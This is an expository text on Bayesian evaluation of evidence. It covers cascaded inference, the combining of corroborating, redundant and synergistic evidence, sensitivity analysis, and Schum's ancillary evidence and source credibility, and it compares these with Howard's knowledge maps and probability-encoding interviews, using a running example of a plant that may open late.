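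A rare event weakens the chain more when it is at the top, next to the hypothesis, than when it is at the bottom. Suppose one step has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.01, and another has 0.9 and 0.1. With the rare event at the top, the chain has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, because false positives at the lower step outnumber true ones. With the rare event at the bottom, the ratio is 4.3.

### Combining two pieces of evidence

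Suppose the site manager also reports that the equipment failed, and is as accurate as the technician (h = 0.9, f = 0.1). Multiplying the two ratios of 4.1 would give 16.9, which is too high because even a certain failure has a ratio of only 8.

The reports are not conditionally independent given H or given its denial, even if the technician and the manager never speak to each other. At a plant that will be on time, the probability of a failed test is 10% before anyone reports anything. After the technician's report it is 50%, which makes a second report more probable too. The manager's report, given the technician's, has the ratio

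L(second | first) = [P(E | H, first)(h − f) + f] / [P(E | not H, first)(h − f) + f]

where h and f are now the manager's rates. The new probabilities of a failure come from Bayes's rule. With h′ and f′ for the technician's rates,

P(E | H, first) = P(E | H)h′ / {P(E | H)h′ + [1 − P(E | H)]f′}

and the same holds for not H. These probabilities are 0.97 for a late plant and 0.50 for a punctual one, so the second report has a ratio of 1.8. The two reports together have a ratio of 7.2, and the probability of a delay is 71%. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, derived ratios of this kind for any number of sources that confirm or contradict one another.

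How much the manager's report adds depends on the technician's credibility. It would add nothing after a perfect technician's report and would have its full ratio of 4.1 after a worthless one. Counting the same event twice is therefore most serious when the first source is good. If both sources had a false-positive rate of 1%, multiplying would give a ratio of 53 instead of the correct 8.0. The manager's own rates may also depend on the first report. If the manager only repeats the technician, h and f are both 1 once the technician has reported a failure, so the manager's report adds nothing.

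Schum and Martin use conditional dependence to distinguish several ways evidence can combine. The table compares the likelihood ratios of four possible second pieces of evidence.

| Second piece of evidence | Alone | After the technician's report | If the failure is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager reports that the equipment failed | 4.1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| The manager reports that it passed | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1 |
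| The contractor has ordered replacement equipment | 7.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| The only supplier of spare parts has closed | 1.4 | 2.5 | 18 |

Corroborating evidence consists of reports of the same event, such as the two reports of failure. It raises confidence in the sources as well as in the event. *A defense of Columbo* gives an example with coloured balls in which each witness tells the truth five times in six. After one witness reports a white ball, the probability that the ball was white is 85%. When a second witness reports white on another draw from the same box, the probability that the first ball was white rises to 95%, because the agreement makes it more probable that the box contains only white balls.

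Contradictory evidence consists of one report that an event happened and another that it did not. The technician and the manager are equally accurate, so their conflicting reports cancel out, because the product of their ratios, 4.1 × 0.24, is about 1. If the manager's error rates were 1% instead of 10%, the two reports together would have a ratio of 0.3 and would favour an opening on time.

Redundant evidence has less force once the other evidence is known. Corroborating reports are redundant in this sense, and so are reports of different events if one event makes the other probable anyway. In the table, the probability that the contractor orders replacement equipment is 0.9 after a failure at a late plant, 0.6 after a failure at a punctual one, and 0.05 without a failure. The order is strong evidence by itself, mainly because it suggests a failure. If the analyst already knows about the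 failure, the order adds only a hint that the fault is serious.

Schum and Martin measure the redundancy of an event F, given an event E, as

R = 1 − log L(F | E) / log L(F)

where L(F) is the likelihood ratio of F alone and L(F | E) is its ratio once E is known. R is 0 if knowing E makes no difference and 1 if it leaves F with no force. For the replacement order it is 0.79. An event is always completely redundant with itself, so for two reports of the same failure R is 1. The manager's report keeps some force only because the technician might be wrong.

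Items of evidence are synergistic when they have more force together than separately. Schum and Martin give the example of a defendant's revolver beside a body in the defendant's apartment, along with testimony that a shot seemed to come from the apartment's window. At the plant, the closure of a parts supplier hardly matters if nothing is broken. The table is based on the assumptions that the closure has nothing to do with how the test went and that a failure with no source of parts makes a delay 98% probable. The closure therefore has a ratio of 1.4 on its own, but 18 once the analyst knows that the equipment failed. An analyst who judged each item separately and multiplied the results would greatly understate the risk.

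### Finding the judgements that matter most

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs of a calculation to see how much the answer changes. Schum did this with likelihood ratios for many forms of evidence and reports that there were always surprises. Some large changes in the inputs had very little effect on the answer, while some "exquisitely small changes" altered it drastically.

The rare failure illustrates both points. With h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, raising P(E | not H) tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, lowers the report's ratio only from 7.3 to 6.9. But if the technician never reports a failure that didn't happen (f = 0), raising f to just 0.01 cuts the ratio from 800 to 66. How much each input matters also depends on the others. If the report came from an automatic log with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the same tenfold change in P(E | not H) would reduce the ratio from 720 to 79.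 An analyst should therefore focus on false positives when the technician is prone to them, and on how rare failures are when the source is a reliable log.

Differences in the source's accuracy between late and punctual plants need particular care. Suppose P(E | not H) is 0.001, h is 0.9, and f is 0.01 at both kinds of plant, so the report's likelihood ratio is 66. If f is instead 0.02 at punctual plants, the ratio falls to 35, even though few people could judge a difference of one percentage point with any confidence.

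Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, explain much of this mathematically. In one of their examples, a Bayesian network gives a 50% probability that someone tampered with a fire alarm, given a report that people are leaving the building and no sign of smoke. They wanted to raise that probability to at least 65%. Reducing the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047 was enough, and so was raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036. No change to any single probability for fire, smoke, the alarm or people leaving would have been enough.

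For an input about a proposition with two possible values, multiplying the input's odds by some factor provably changes the odds of the conclusion by at most that factor. Moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes its odds by only 4%, so it cannot matter much, but moving one from 0.01 to 0.02 roughly doubles the odds, so it might matter a great deal. People judging probabilities tend to think of both as a difference of one percentage point, but for inputs close to 0 or 1, they should ask whether the true odds could be several times larger or smaller.

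An analyst can also work backwards from the conclusion. In the original plant example, with P(E | not H) = 0.1 and h = 0.9, a delay is more probable than not as long as L is above 3. Solving the formula for f shows that this holds if the false-positive rate f is below 0.18. If f is 0.1, the hit rate h could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 without reversing the conclusion. The analyst therefore needs grounds for thinking that f is below 0.18, but doesn't need its exact value.

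Changing one input at a time can miss errors that are harmless separately but serious together. It also takes the chart as given, so it cannot reveal a missing step or a dependence that nobody thought of. The equations also grow quickly, and Schum found that deriving them by hand became unmanageable as the combinations of evidence grew more complex. In 1980 Anne Martin wrote a computer program that could work out the appropriate ratio for a given structure. Schum still prefers a written equation when the problem is simple enough, because it shows why the answer comes out as it does, while network software hides the calculation. In the plant example, the analyst can see from the equation that it would help to look for evidence about how the technician might come to report a failure that never happened.

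## Ancillary evidence: evidence about the evidence

Suppose the analyst learns that the technician has a grudge against the contractor. If such grudges are equally common at late and punctual plants, the grudge alone doesn't change the probability of a delay. But it weakens the technician's report, because a person with a grudge is more likely to invent a failure. The grudge is ancillary evidence. Schum calls an item directly relevant if someone can construct a plausible chain of reasoning from it to the proposition at issue. He calls it ancillary if it bears on the strength of a link in a chain that starts from other evidence.

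The distinction is easy to write in terms of probability. Let A stand for the grudge. Its own likelihood ratio is 1, because P(A | H) equals P(A | not H). Once the analyst knows about it, however, the likelihood ratio of the technician's report (E*) becomes

L = P(E* | H, A) / P(E* | not H, A)

which can differ greatly from the ratio without A. The two items together have a ratio of 1 × L, so the grudge affects the conclusion only through the report. If the technician had reported nothing and the analyst had not expected a report, the probability of a delay would still be 25%.

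Few items are purely ancillary. The word describes an item's role in a particular argument, and the same item can be both direct and ancillary evidence. In the Hatchett case, the strychnine that the wife's lover gave her was directly relevant to how Young died and also ancillary to her testimony about Young's symptoms. The closure of the plant's parts supplier could go on the chart as weak direct evidence of a delay, or as ancillary evidence about the step from a failed test to a delay.

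Background knowledge is more general than ancillary evidence. The technician's resentment of the firm is ancillary evidence, while the fact that people sometimes lie about firms they resent is background knowledge. The analyst needs both, because someone who didn't know how resentful people behave couldn't see why the grudge matters.

Ancillary evidence also differs from a reference class, but it helps show which classes a case belongs to. *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016), a blog post that applies Schum's ideas to ancient history, points out that a class defined by everything known about a witness will be too specific to have any frequencies.

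### Testing a generalisation

Ancillary evidence helps an analyst judge how credible a source is and whether a generalisation holds in the case at hand.

The generalisation "equipment that fails usually takes weeks to repair" may hold for most plants but not for the one in question. Schum adapted a way of checking such generalisations from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* quotes Schum recommending a variety of tests, "each one designed to invalidate this generalization" for the particular witness and testimony. The analyst can test the generalisation about equipment in the same way, by asking whether the fault was only a loose sensor, whether the site has spare parts, and whether the crew has dealt with this fault before. The more of these tests it survives, the more reason there is to rely on it here. An untested generalisation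 may still be true, but the step in the argument that depends on it has little support.

Suppose the generalisation fails a test because the crew fixed the same fault within a day at its last three sites. The analyst might then raise the probability on the chart of a failed test at a plant with enough time for repairs from 0.08 to 0.3, since a failed test there is now quite compatible with having enough time. If the other seven judgements stay the same, the likelihood ratio of the technician's report falls from 4.0 to 2.2 and the probability of a delay falls from 57% to 42%.

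Cohen's method grades a generalisation by the tests it has survived. This grade is not a probability, so an analyst who has run three tests still has to decide how much the results should change the 0.08.

Schum equates ancillary evidence with Toulmin's "backing", but the two match only loosely. Backing supports a rule in general, as medical experience supports the rule that certain symptoms indicate strychnine poisoning. Schum's tests assess whether the rule applies to a particular person or event.

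### The attributes of a human source

Schum divides questions about a human source into competence and credibility. Competence has two attributes:

- **Access:** whether the source was in a position to observe the event or otherwise obtain the information.
- **Understanding:** whether the source knew what they were observing well enough to give an intelligible account of it.

Credibility has three:

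- **Veracity:** whether the source believes what they are saying.
- **Objectivity:** whether the source formed that belief from the evidence of their senses, and not from what they expected or wanted.
- **Observational sensitivity:** how accurate their senses were, given their physical condition and the conditions at the time.

The three credibility attributes come from an analysis of knowledge that goes back to Plato, in which a person knows that an event happened if it did happen, the person had good evidence of it, and the person believed it. Someone who hears testimony has to work backwards from the report to the witness's belief, from the belief to the witness's senses, and from the senses to the event. Schum (1989), in *Knowledge, probability, and credibility*, therefore treated the assessment of a witness as a cascaded inference of its own. Schum was aware that philosophers have produced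 many counterexamples to the analysis as a definition of knowledge, but they matter little here because he only needs a list of the places where a report can go wrong.

Splitting credibility up in this way shows how the attributes combine. Let s₁ be the probability that the technician's senses indicate a failure if there was one, and s₀ the probability that they do so if there wasn't. Let o₁ and o₀ be the probabilities that the technician believes there was a failure with and without that sensory evidence, and v₁ and v₀ the probabilities that the technician reports one with and without that belief. If each stage depends only on the one before it, the gap between the hit rate (h) and the false-positive rate (f) is

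h − f = (s₁ − s₀)(o₁ − o₀)(v₁ − v₀)

If any of the three gaps is zero, h equals f and the report is worthless as evidence, however good the witness is otherwise. Three gaps of 0.9 multiply to only 0.73.

The next table shows how different discoveries about the technician could change h and f. It keeps the earlier judgements that a failed test has probability 0.8 at a late plant and 0.1 at a punctual one. The new values of h and f are illustrative.

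| What the analyst learns | Attribute | h | f | L | Probability of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 58% |
| The technician was away that day and is guessing | Access | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 25% |
| The technician often confuses trial runs with acceptance tests | Understanding | 0.9 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 45% |
| The technician has a grudge against the contractor | Veracity | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 42% |
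| The technician loses a bonus if news of a failure gets out | Veracity | 0.5 | 0.02 | 5.9 | 66% |
| The technician was sure beforehand that the equipment would fail | Objectivity | 0.95 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 43% |
| The technician read the display from across a dark hall | Observational sensitivity | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 44% |

If the technician was absent, h moves towards f, because a person who is guessing is equally likely to report a failure whether or not one happened. If the technician had heard about the test from a colleague, though, h would stay above f. Poor viewing conditions also narrow the gap between h and f, by causing both missed failures and false alarms. A grudge mainly raises f. A strong expectation of failure raises both rates, but f can rise further because it starts lower.

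Veracity can move the ratio in either direction. A technician who would lose a bonus for reporting a failure will keep quiet about many real ones, but has almost no reason to invent one. The incentive therefore lowers h, but lowers f proportionally more. This makes the technician's report of a failure stronger evidence than a neutral witness's, so an analyst who discounted it for bias would be adjusting in the wrong direction.

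In *Assessing the Believability of Evidence*, Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2016) call it a basic error in intelligence analysis to treat a source's competence as evidence of credibility. A technician who stood beside the equipment throughout the test had excellent access but could still lie about the result.

*From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services assess informants, objects that a source need not understand the information it passes on. A mole might give a colleague true information to pass to the other side while telling the colleague that it is false. The colleague transmits the message perfectly well without understanding or believing it. This shows that understanding doesn't matter when someone only relays a message, but it does matter when the report is the source's own interpretation, as when a technician watches a machine stop and concludes that it has failed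 its acceptance test.

Memory complicates Schum's scheme because a witness may believe one thing at the time of an event and another when testifying. Schum accepts this in *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* and says that anyone can split his chain into more steps. If the technician told a different story last month, the technician may be lying now or may have come to believe something different.

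### Physical items and second-hand reports

Objects and instruments raise other questions, which Schum lists as authenticity, reliability and accuracy. Authenticity is whether the item is what people take it to be. He recalls a high-quality intelligence photograph that led analysts to a wrong conclusion because someone had mislabelled it, and they thought it was two days old when it was about two weeks old. *Intelligence Analysis*, a textbook he co-wrote, raises the same issue about a video of two men with backpacks near the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Anyone can watch the video repeatedly, but that doesn't establish that the camera recorded it on that street before the bombs went off.

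A device is reliable if it gives the same result when the process is repeated, and accurate if it can distinguish what it needs to distinguish. If the plant has an automatic log of the test, the analyst could ask whether the file comes from the acceptance test or the trial run, whether the sensor gives steady readings, and whether it can distinguish a real fault from a loose cable. A reliable log can still have a high f, because a loose cable could produce the same false alarm every time.

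With second-hand testimony, the analyst must judge the veracity, objectivity and observational sensitivity of every person in the chain. If the site manager says that the technician saw the test fail, the analyst has six attributes to judge, and must also allow for the possibility that the technician said nothing at all. A report is worthless only if it is equally probable whether or not the event happened, and ignorance about a witness is not a reason to think so. *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* therefore overstates the problem when it calls such hearsay worthless if the original witness's credibility is unknown. In that case, the analyst should keep the likelihood ratio modest and expect that it could change a lot.

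### The list of questions

Lawyers have been challenging and defending witnesses for centuries, and Schum used their experience to check his three credibility attributes. He searched more than fifty treatises on evidence law and found 24 questions that lawyers ask to support or undermine a witness. By his count, sixteen bear on exactly one attribute, four on either of two, and three on all three, which leaves one question unaccounted for. He found none that fell outside the three attributes. The result is reassuring, although he sorted the questions himself and the categories are broad.

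Schum and Morris (2007) used this legal material in a list of questions for assessing human sources of intelligence, covering competence as well as credibility. For the technician, questions under the five headings could include:

- **Access:** Was the technician on site when the test ran? Did the technician watch it or hear about it later?
- **Understanding:** Does the technician know what the equipment has to do to pass?
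- **Veracity:** Does the technician gain or lose anything if people believe the report? Has the technician told anyone a different story?
- **Objectivity:** Had the technician predicted a failure before the test began?
- **Observational sensitivity:** How far away was the display, and how good was the light?

A list like this is most useful for showing what the analyst hasn't asked. Someone impressed by a detailed eyewitness account may have three good answers about access and none about veracity. The list has no rule for turning answers into h and f, and the answers may overlap. For example, a prediction of failure might show poor objectivity, or it might show that the technician understands the equipment better than anyone else.

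### Schum's argument for relying on ancillary evidence

Schum uses ancillary evidence to answer the question of where likelihoods come from when there are no statistics. His argument, set out in steps, is:

1. The events at issue are singular.
2. So there are no frequencies to support the likelihoods.
3. Without the ancillary evidence, an analyst would have no basis for judging the likelihoods.
4. Therefore the ancillary evidence is the basis for judging them.

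**Singular events and frequencies.** Every event, even a coin toss, is singular when described in enough detail. This technician will report on this test only once, but technicians report on tests all the time. So step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 alone. It also requires that no group of similar events is both close enough to the case and large enough to count.

*From Unreliable Sources* argues that the share of an informant's past reports that proved true is usually meaningless, because the informant has made too few comparable reports and may be reliable about one subject and unreliable about another. The essay describes a 2003 NATO standard that uses this kind of track record to grade informants from A to E, with F for those who have no record. An adversary can exploit the system by supplying many true but trivial reports before one important lie.

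The share of a source's reports that proved true is neither h nor f, because it also depends on how common the reported event is. Suppose a technician reports 90% of the failures that occur (h = 0.9) and wrongly reports a failure in 10% of the tests that the equipment passes (f = 0.1). At sites where half of all tests fail, 90% of this technician's reports of failure are true. At sites where one test in ten fails, only 50% are true, although the technician is just as accurate. Estimating f requires counting the tests that the equipment passed and finding out how often the technician reported a failure anyway.

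Laboratory experiments measure h and f directly. In signal detection studies, researchers know on which trials they presented a faint sound or light, so they can count hits and false positives. But Schum points out that the subjects have no motive to lie, so researchers learn about their observational sensitivity and some aspects of their objectivity, but hardly anything about their veracity. Statistics are more useful for instruments. *Credibility Models* (Twardy et al., 2007) contrasts physical sensors, which have well-known error models, with people, websites and news reports, where an analyst has to treat attributes such as objectivity and veracity as unknown.

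Step 2 is therefore too strong. Frequencies rarely settle a likelihood for a human witness, but they can provide a starting point for part of it. Statistics and ancillary evidence are not really alternatives, because statistics on the technician's past reports are also ancillary evidence about the present one.

Step 3 is false if it means that only ancillary evidence can support the likelihoods. An analyst who knew nothing about the technician would still have some reason to think that h is higher than f, because people on building sites usually know whether a test failed and usually say what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more generally that people can base degrees of belief on common sense and experience when frequencies are unavailable. Ancillary evidence itself depends on such background knowledge, since the technician's absence matters only because absent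 people tend to know less.

Schum gives a better description in *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence*, where he calls generalisations and ancillary evidence together the "glue" of an argument. The generalisation gives the analyst a rough likelihood for witnesses of this sort, and the ancillary evidence gives reasons to adjust it for this particular witness. Ancillary evidence therefore makes a likelihood specific to the case. This conclusion is weaker than step 4 but still important, because two analysts who share the same general knowledge will often disagree about this adjustment.

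Ancillary evidence shows the direction of an adjustment better than its size. The table uses 0.3 for f when the technician has a grudge, but the grudge doesn't rule out 0.2 or 0.5. With f at 0.2, the report has a likelihood ratio of 2.8 and the probability of a delay is 48%. With f at 0.5, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability is 34%. An analyst could report this range, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists intervals and sets of probabilities among the ways to express such judgements. The range is enough to conclude that a delay is less likely than not, but it might be too wide for someone deciding how much to spend on insurance.

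More ancillary evidence can narrow the range. In *Robust Trust in Expert Testimony*, Dahlman, Wahlberg and Sarwar argue that criminal courts should require evidence to be robust, meaning that further information would be unlikely to change the probability of guilt. They propose that judges review an expert's testimony for competence, motivation, external strength, internal strength and relevance. They acknowledge that assessing robustness is difficult because a judge has to estimate the effect of information that nobody has presented.

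Ancillary evidence may itself need support. The analyst may know that the technician was away only because a colleague said so, and the colleague might be mistaken or lying. Evidence about the colleague would then be evidence about ancillary evidence, and so on without an obvious end.

Doubt about ancillary evidence is easy to include in the calculation. Suppose that, after hearing the colleague, the analyst is 80% sure that the technician was away and therefore guessing. The false-alarm rate f is 0.1 either way, but the hit rate h is 0.1 if the technician was guessing and 0.9 if not. The average hit rate is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, which gives the report a likelihood ratio of 2.0 and makes the probability of a delay 40%. Averaging the two likelihood ratios, 1 and 4.1, would give 1.6, which is wrong because the likelihoods have to be averaged before one is divided by the other.

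If the analyst were instead 70% sure about the absence, the probability of a delay would be 44%, and if 90% sure, it would be 34%. Investigating the colleague is worthwhile if that difference matters to someone's decision. The regress has no logical end, but an analyst can stop once further doubts would make no practical difference. The last judgements in the chain will then rest on general experience, as they do in most reasoning about testimony.

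### Should ancillary evidence be part of the network?

Schum keeps ancillary evidence outside the inference network. On his charts, lines from the ancillary items point at the arrows between other propositions but do not connect to them. He treats the items as reasons for the probabilities on those arrows and gives them no probabilities of their own in the calculation. He cites Howard's evocative information as a precedent.

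He gives two reasons. One is that it would take "a prodigious imagination" to construct arguments from some ancillary items to the main hypothesis. For example, a witness who was hiding under a workbench when shots were fired could not have seen who fired them, but the hiding itself has no bearing on who did. The other is that, without statistics, we need the ancillary evidence as the basis for judging the likelihoods.

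The first reason is a good one for a Wigmore chart, where every chain has to lead up to the hypothesis. It is weaker for a Bayesian network, where an arrow can go from the technician's absence to the technician's report. The table for the report then contains one pair of values for h and f if the technician is present and another if the technician is absent, so nobody has to explain how an absence could cause a delay.

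The second reason points to a real difficulty. Moving an item into the network still requires judgement, because someone has to supply the probabilities in the larger table, and no statistics exist for those either. A report that depends only on whether the equipment failed needs two probabilities. If it also depends on k true-or-false ancillary facts, it needs 2^(k+1), which is 64 for five facts. Few people have a considered opinion about how often a resentful, short-sighted technician who was present but expected a failure would report one that didn't happen. The problem is not minor, since 231 of the 395 items in Schum's analysis of the Sacco and Vanzetti case were ancillary.

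Hepler, Dawid and Leucari (2007), in *Object-oriented graphical representations of complex patterns of evidence*, try to combine the best features of Wigmore charts and Bayesian networks. They agree that a single diagram of direct evidence, ancillary evidence and evidence about the ancillary evidence can be messy and hard to interpret, so they let one network contain others. The main diagram might show the technician's credibility as a single box, which a reader can open to see the details. Because the same patterns recur, an analyst can build a general network for witness credibility once, then copy and edit it for each witness. Norman Fenton, Martin Neil and David Lagnado have also proposed reusable patterns for legal arguments, including one in which a source's accuracy is a separate node with an arrow to the source's report.

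These designs reduce clutter and repeated work, but they don't provide the probabilities. A ready-made pattern may also tempt an analyst to reuse probabilities estimated for a different witness.

The best argument for putting ancillary evidence in the network is that one fact can affect several sources. Suppose the technician and the site manager both read the result from the same display, and all their false reports come from faults in it. Each still has an f of 0.1, so an analyst who judges them one at a time will notice nothing unusual. If their errors were independent, their two reports of failure would have a combined likelihood ratio of 7.2. With the shared display, the ratio is about 3.9, no better than one report alone. A network with a node for the display makes this correction automatically, while an analyst who leaves the display out of the network has to remember to make it.

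An analyst can also use a network to revise the assessment of a source. In the model that Twardy and colleagues describe, every report is evidence about its source's attributes. For example, an analyst might think there is a 20% chance that the technician has a grudge, which would raise f from 0.1 to 0.3. When the technician reports a failure, the chance of a grudge rises to 27%, because a technician with a grudge is more likely to make that report. If h and f are fixed numbers on an arrow, the calculation can't represent this change.

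*From Unreliable Sources* rejects one form of such revision, judging a source's reliability by whether other sources agree. It calls this a fallacy that adversaries exploit by planting several false reports that support one another. The danger is real, but the rule is too broad, because agreement between independent sources is a good reason to trust them more. Planted reports are not independent, and an analyst who suspects a common origin can add a node for it.

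The two approaches give the same answer when the analyst is certain about the grudge and it affects only the technician's report, because P(E* | E, A) is the same number whether it comes from one row of a network's table or goes straight into the formula for L. In that case, it is easier to leave the grudge out of the network and record it as the reason for the number. Adding a node for the ancillary fact is worth the extra work when the analyst is unsure whether the fact is true, when it affects more than one source, or when later evidence may change the assessment of it.

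## Evocative information in decision analysis

Schum held that his ancillary evidence "corresponds with" Howard's evocative information, because both support a probability in the calculation without being assigned one themselves. He saw this correspondence even though Wigmore's charts were meant to help lawyers argue about what had happened, and Howard's diagrams to help people choose what to do.

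### Influence diagrams and knowledge maps

An influence diagram is a picture of a decision. Rectangles stand for choices, ovals for uncertain events or quantities, and another node for how much the decision-maker values the outcome. Suppose a customer of the plant has to decide whether to buy supplies elsewhere in case it opens late. The diagram would have a rectangle for the purchase and an oval for the delay, with arrows from both to a node for the customer's costs.

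*Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (2013) traces influence diagrams to work by Miller, Merkhofer and Howard in 1976, which Howard and James Matheson extended in a 1981 report. That report, printed in a journal as *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), says that computers can process the diagrams and people in all walks of life can easily understand them. Before the journal printed it, people who wanted to read the report had to track down a copy, according to Horvitz (2005) in *From the Guest Editor*.

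An arrow between two ovals stands for relevance, not necessarily causation, and Howard later preferred the term "relevance diagram" for a diagram that shows only uncertainties. A missing arrow implies that some propositions are independent once others are known. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, observes that people find it easier to judge whether events are independent than to say how probable they are, which is a good reason to draw the diagram before asking for numbers.

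A knowledge map is the part of an influence diagram that deals with uncertainties. Howard wanted a way to write down the fragmented information people have in their heads. A person starts with the uncertain quantity, adds whatever seems relevant to it, and then decides which of these items should have probabilities, leaving the rest as evocative.

For example, an engineer might be asked whether repairs after a failed test will use up the spare time in the plant's schedule. The engineer writes down the stock of spare parts, the crew's experience, the contractor's record on other sites, and a similar breakdown at another plant. The engineer assigns a probability only to the spare parts, say 0.4 that the right part is in stock. The engineer then judges that the probability of repairs using up the spare time is 0.5 if the part is in stock and 0.95 if it isn't. The overall probability is 0.4 ×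 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77. The crew, the contractor and the other breakdown don't appear in this calculation, but the engineer considered them when choosing 0.5 and 0.95.

Howard also describes two special kinds of map. One is the redundant map, which is used when the judgements a person finds most comfortable do not fit any proper order of assessment. The engineer may be happy to judge the probability of a delay after a failed test and after a passed one, and also the probability of a failed test if the plant is late and if it is on time. These judgements run in both directions between the same two propositions, so they would form a loop in an ordinary network. They also overlap, because any three of them determine the fourth.

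Suppose the engineer says that a test has an 80% chance of failing if the plant will be late and a 10% chance if it will be on time. The engineer also puts the probability of a delay at 50% after a failed test and 7% after a passed one. By Bayes's rule, the 50% implies that the probability of a delay was 11% before the test, while the 7% implies that it was 25%. Changing the 50% to 73% would make all four judgements consistent, but so would other changes. The engineer must therefore decide which judgement was the least well founded and revise it.

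A disjoint map is used when an assessment doesn't need a complete joint distribution (a probability for every combination of the propositions). Someone who wants only the two likelihoods of the technician's report could map what might happen if the plant is late and what might happen if it is on time, without judging how probable a delay is. More generally, *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* shows how to work out from the arrows exactly which numbers a particular conditional probability requires.

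Heckerman's project shows how much work a large map takes. Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, covered more than 60 diseases and more than 100 findings. An early version wrongly treated all the findings as independent given the disease. Heckerman and a medical expert then tried to draw the dependencies for the whole field at once and failed. They succeeded in about 40 hours by comparing two diseases at a time and noting which findings distinguished them. Grouping diseases for which a finding was equally probable reduced the number of probabilities the expert had to judge from 75,000 to 14,000. Heckerman found that the better diagnoses were well worth the extra effort. However, a map of diseases and findings does not include the patients an expert remembers while judging the probabilities.

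### Drawing out knowledge before asking for probabilities

A drawing is not the only way to evoke information. Eleven years before Howard's paper, Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, described an interview that analysts at SRI International, a research institute in California, used with experts. It has five phases:

1. **Motivating:** the interviewer explains the task and looks for motives that could distort the answers.
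2. **Structuring:** the two of them define the uncertain quantity.
3. **Conditioning:** the interviewer draws out what the assessor knows and tries to counteract biases.
4. **Encoding:** the assessor gives probabilities.
5. **Verifying:** the interviewer checks that the assessor really believes them.

A typical interview takes 30 to 90 minutes, and in about half of cases the first three phases take longer than the encoding. Stael von Holstein and Matheson justify this preparation by noting that an assessor who starts with numbers will use whatever information comes to mind first, and may later remember something that invalidates all the earlier answers.

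The definition of the quantity has to pass the clairvoyant test, meaning that someone who could see the future could give the answer without asking what the question meant. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know the kind and quantity of wheat, the date, the exchange, and whether to give the buying or selling price. "The plant will open late" also fails, since the owner might open a single production line and call that an opening. "The plant will not have shipped any product from its second line by midnight on 30 June" comes much closer to passing.

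The interviewer may also need to divide the quantity into cases. Someone forecasting sales of a new product may keep wondering whether a competitor will launch a similar one. Making a separate forecast for each case is then easier than combining both in one.

**Balancing general and specific information.** Specific information concerns the case itself, such as the design of a new aircraft whose maintenance cost the assessor has to estimate. General information concerns similar cases, such as the maintenance costs of earlier aircraft and how far they differed from forecasts. Stael von Holstein and Matheson think neglecting general information may be the most important error in intuitive judgement.

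Their remedy is to ask the assessor what they would have estimated before receiving the specific information, and then how much that information should change the estimate. If the information predicts outcomes poorly, the estimate should stay close to the average for similar cases. An assessor who can't think of a suitable group of cases can imagine what another expert would estimate without the specific information.

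In one of their examples, a company expected high demand for a new product, but a market test went slightly badly. The company concluded that demand would be low, even though such tests had not been very accurate in the past. Suppose the company had started with an 80% probability of high demand, and that a result like this one had a probability of 0.4 if demand was high and 0.6 if it was low. The probability of high demand should then have fallen only to 73%. Asking for the earlier opinion and the two likelihoods separately stops the latest news from replacing everything the company already knew.

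**Looking back from the future.** The interviewer picks an extreme outcome and asks the assessor to suppose it has already happened and explain it. People find it fairly easy to explain an outcome once they are told it occurred, even hypothetically. The explanations can reveal possibilities the assessor hadn't considered and assumptions they hadn't mentioned. They can also make the assessor less attached to a starting figure, such as last year's sales or the number in the official plan.

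The same question works for the likelihoods of a report. To estimate the technician's false-positive rate, f, an analyst can ask an engineer who knows the site to suppose that the equipment passed its test but the technician reported a failure. The engineer might then remember that there was an informal trial run the same week, or that the sensor cable often comes loose. The engineer might not have thought of either if asked only how often the technician is wrong.

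### A sample interview

Stael von Holstein and Matheson present a simulation of a real interview, with the product and the numbers disguised. A company wants to know how many units of a new machine, THETA, it would sell in a year once the market had matured. The assessor is a marketing specialist and former salesman who, by his own account, beat his sales estimates by 400% each year for four years. He has learned to estimate low, but he also wants the project to go ahead, so he has reasons to answer both too low and too high. The interviewer assures him that nobody will treat a probability as a commitment.

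Asked to compare THETA with similar machines, he says that such products outsell their forecasts about half the time. One sold four times its forecast, while a failure might sell only a tenth. This suggests that THETA's sales could be far above or below the official forecast of about 1,000.

He first gives 2,000 as a very high figure. When the interviewer asks him to suppose that sales have reached it, he explains that the market might keep growing, management might give strong support, and rival devices might fail. Asked what could push sales even higher, he mentions that some colleagues want to use THETA for inventory control. His estimates up to this point have covered only sales for accounting. When he includes the other uses, he raises his high figure to 3,000 and gives sales one chance in ten of exceeding it.

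The interviewer and the specialist had already agreed to discuss total domestic sales about four years after launch. A clairvoyant could probably have answered that question, but the specialist was answering a narrower one, and the misunderstanding came out when they talked about extreme outcomes. The clairvoyant test checks how a question is worded, so it cannot show whether the assessor is answering the question as worded.

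The specialist gives 500 as his low estimate of sales and at first can't see how sales could fall below it. When the interviewer insists on one specific story, the specialist describes a small sales staff, a weak market, a faulty timing device and a high price. The interviewer then rules out some of these problems by assuming that the machine meets its specification and that the sales force fully supports it. Under those assumptions, the specialist gives one chance in 20 of selling fewer than 500.

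That probability does not cover the risk that the timing device fails, so the company has to account for that risk elsewhere in its analysis, or its overall range for sales will be too narrow. An assumption does no harm once everyone knows about it, but the specialist's first answers depended on several that nobody had stated.

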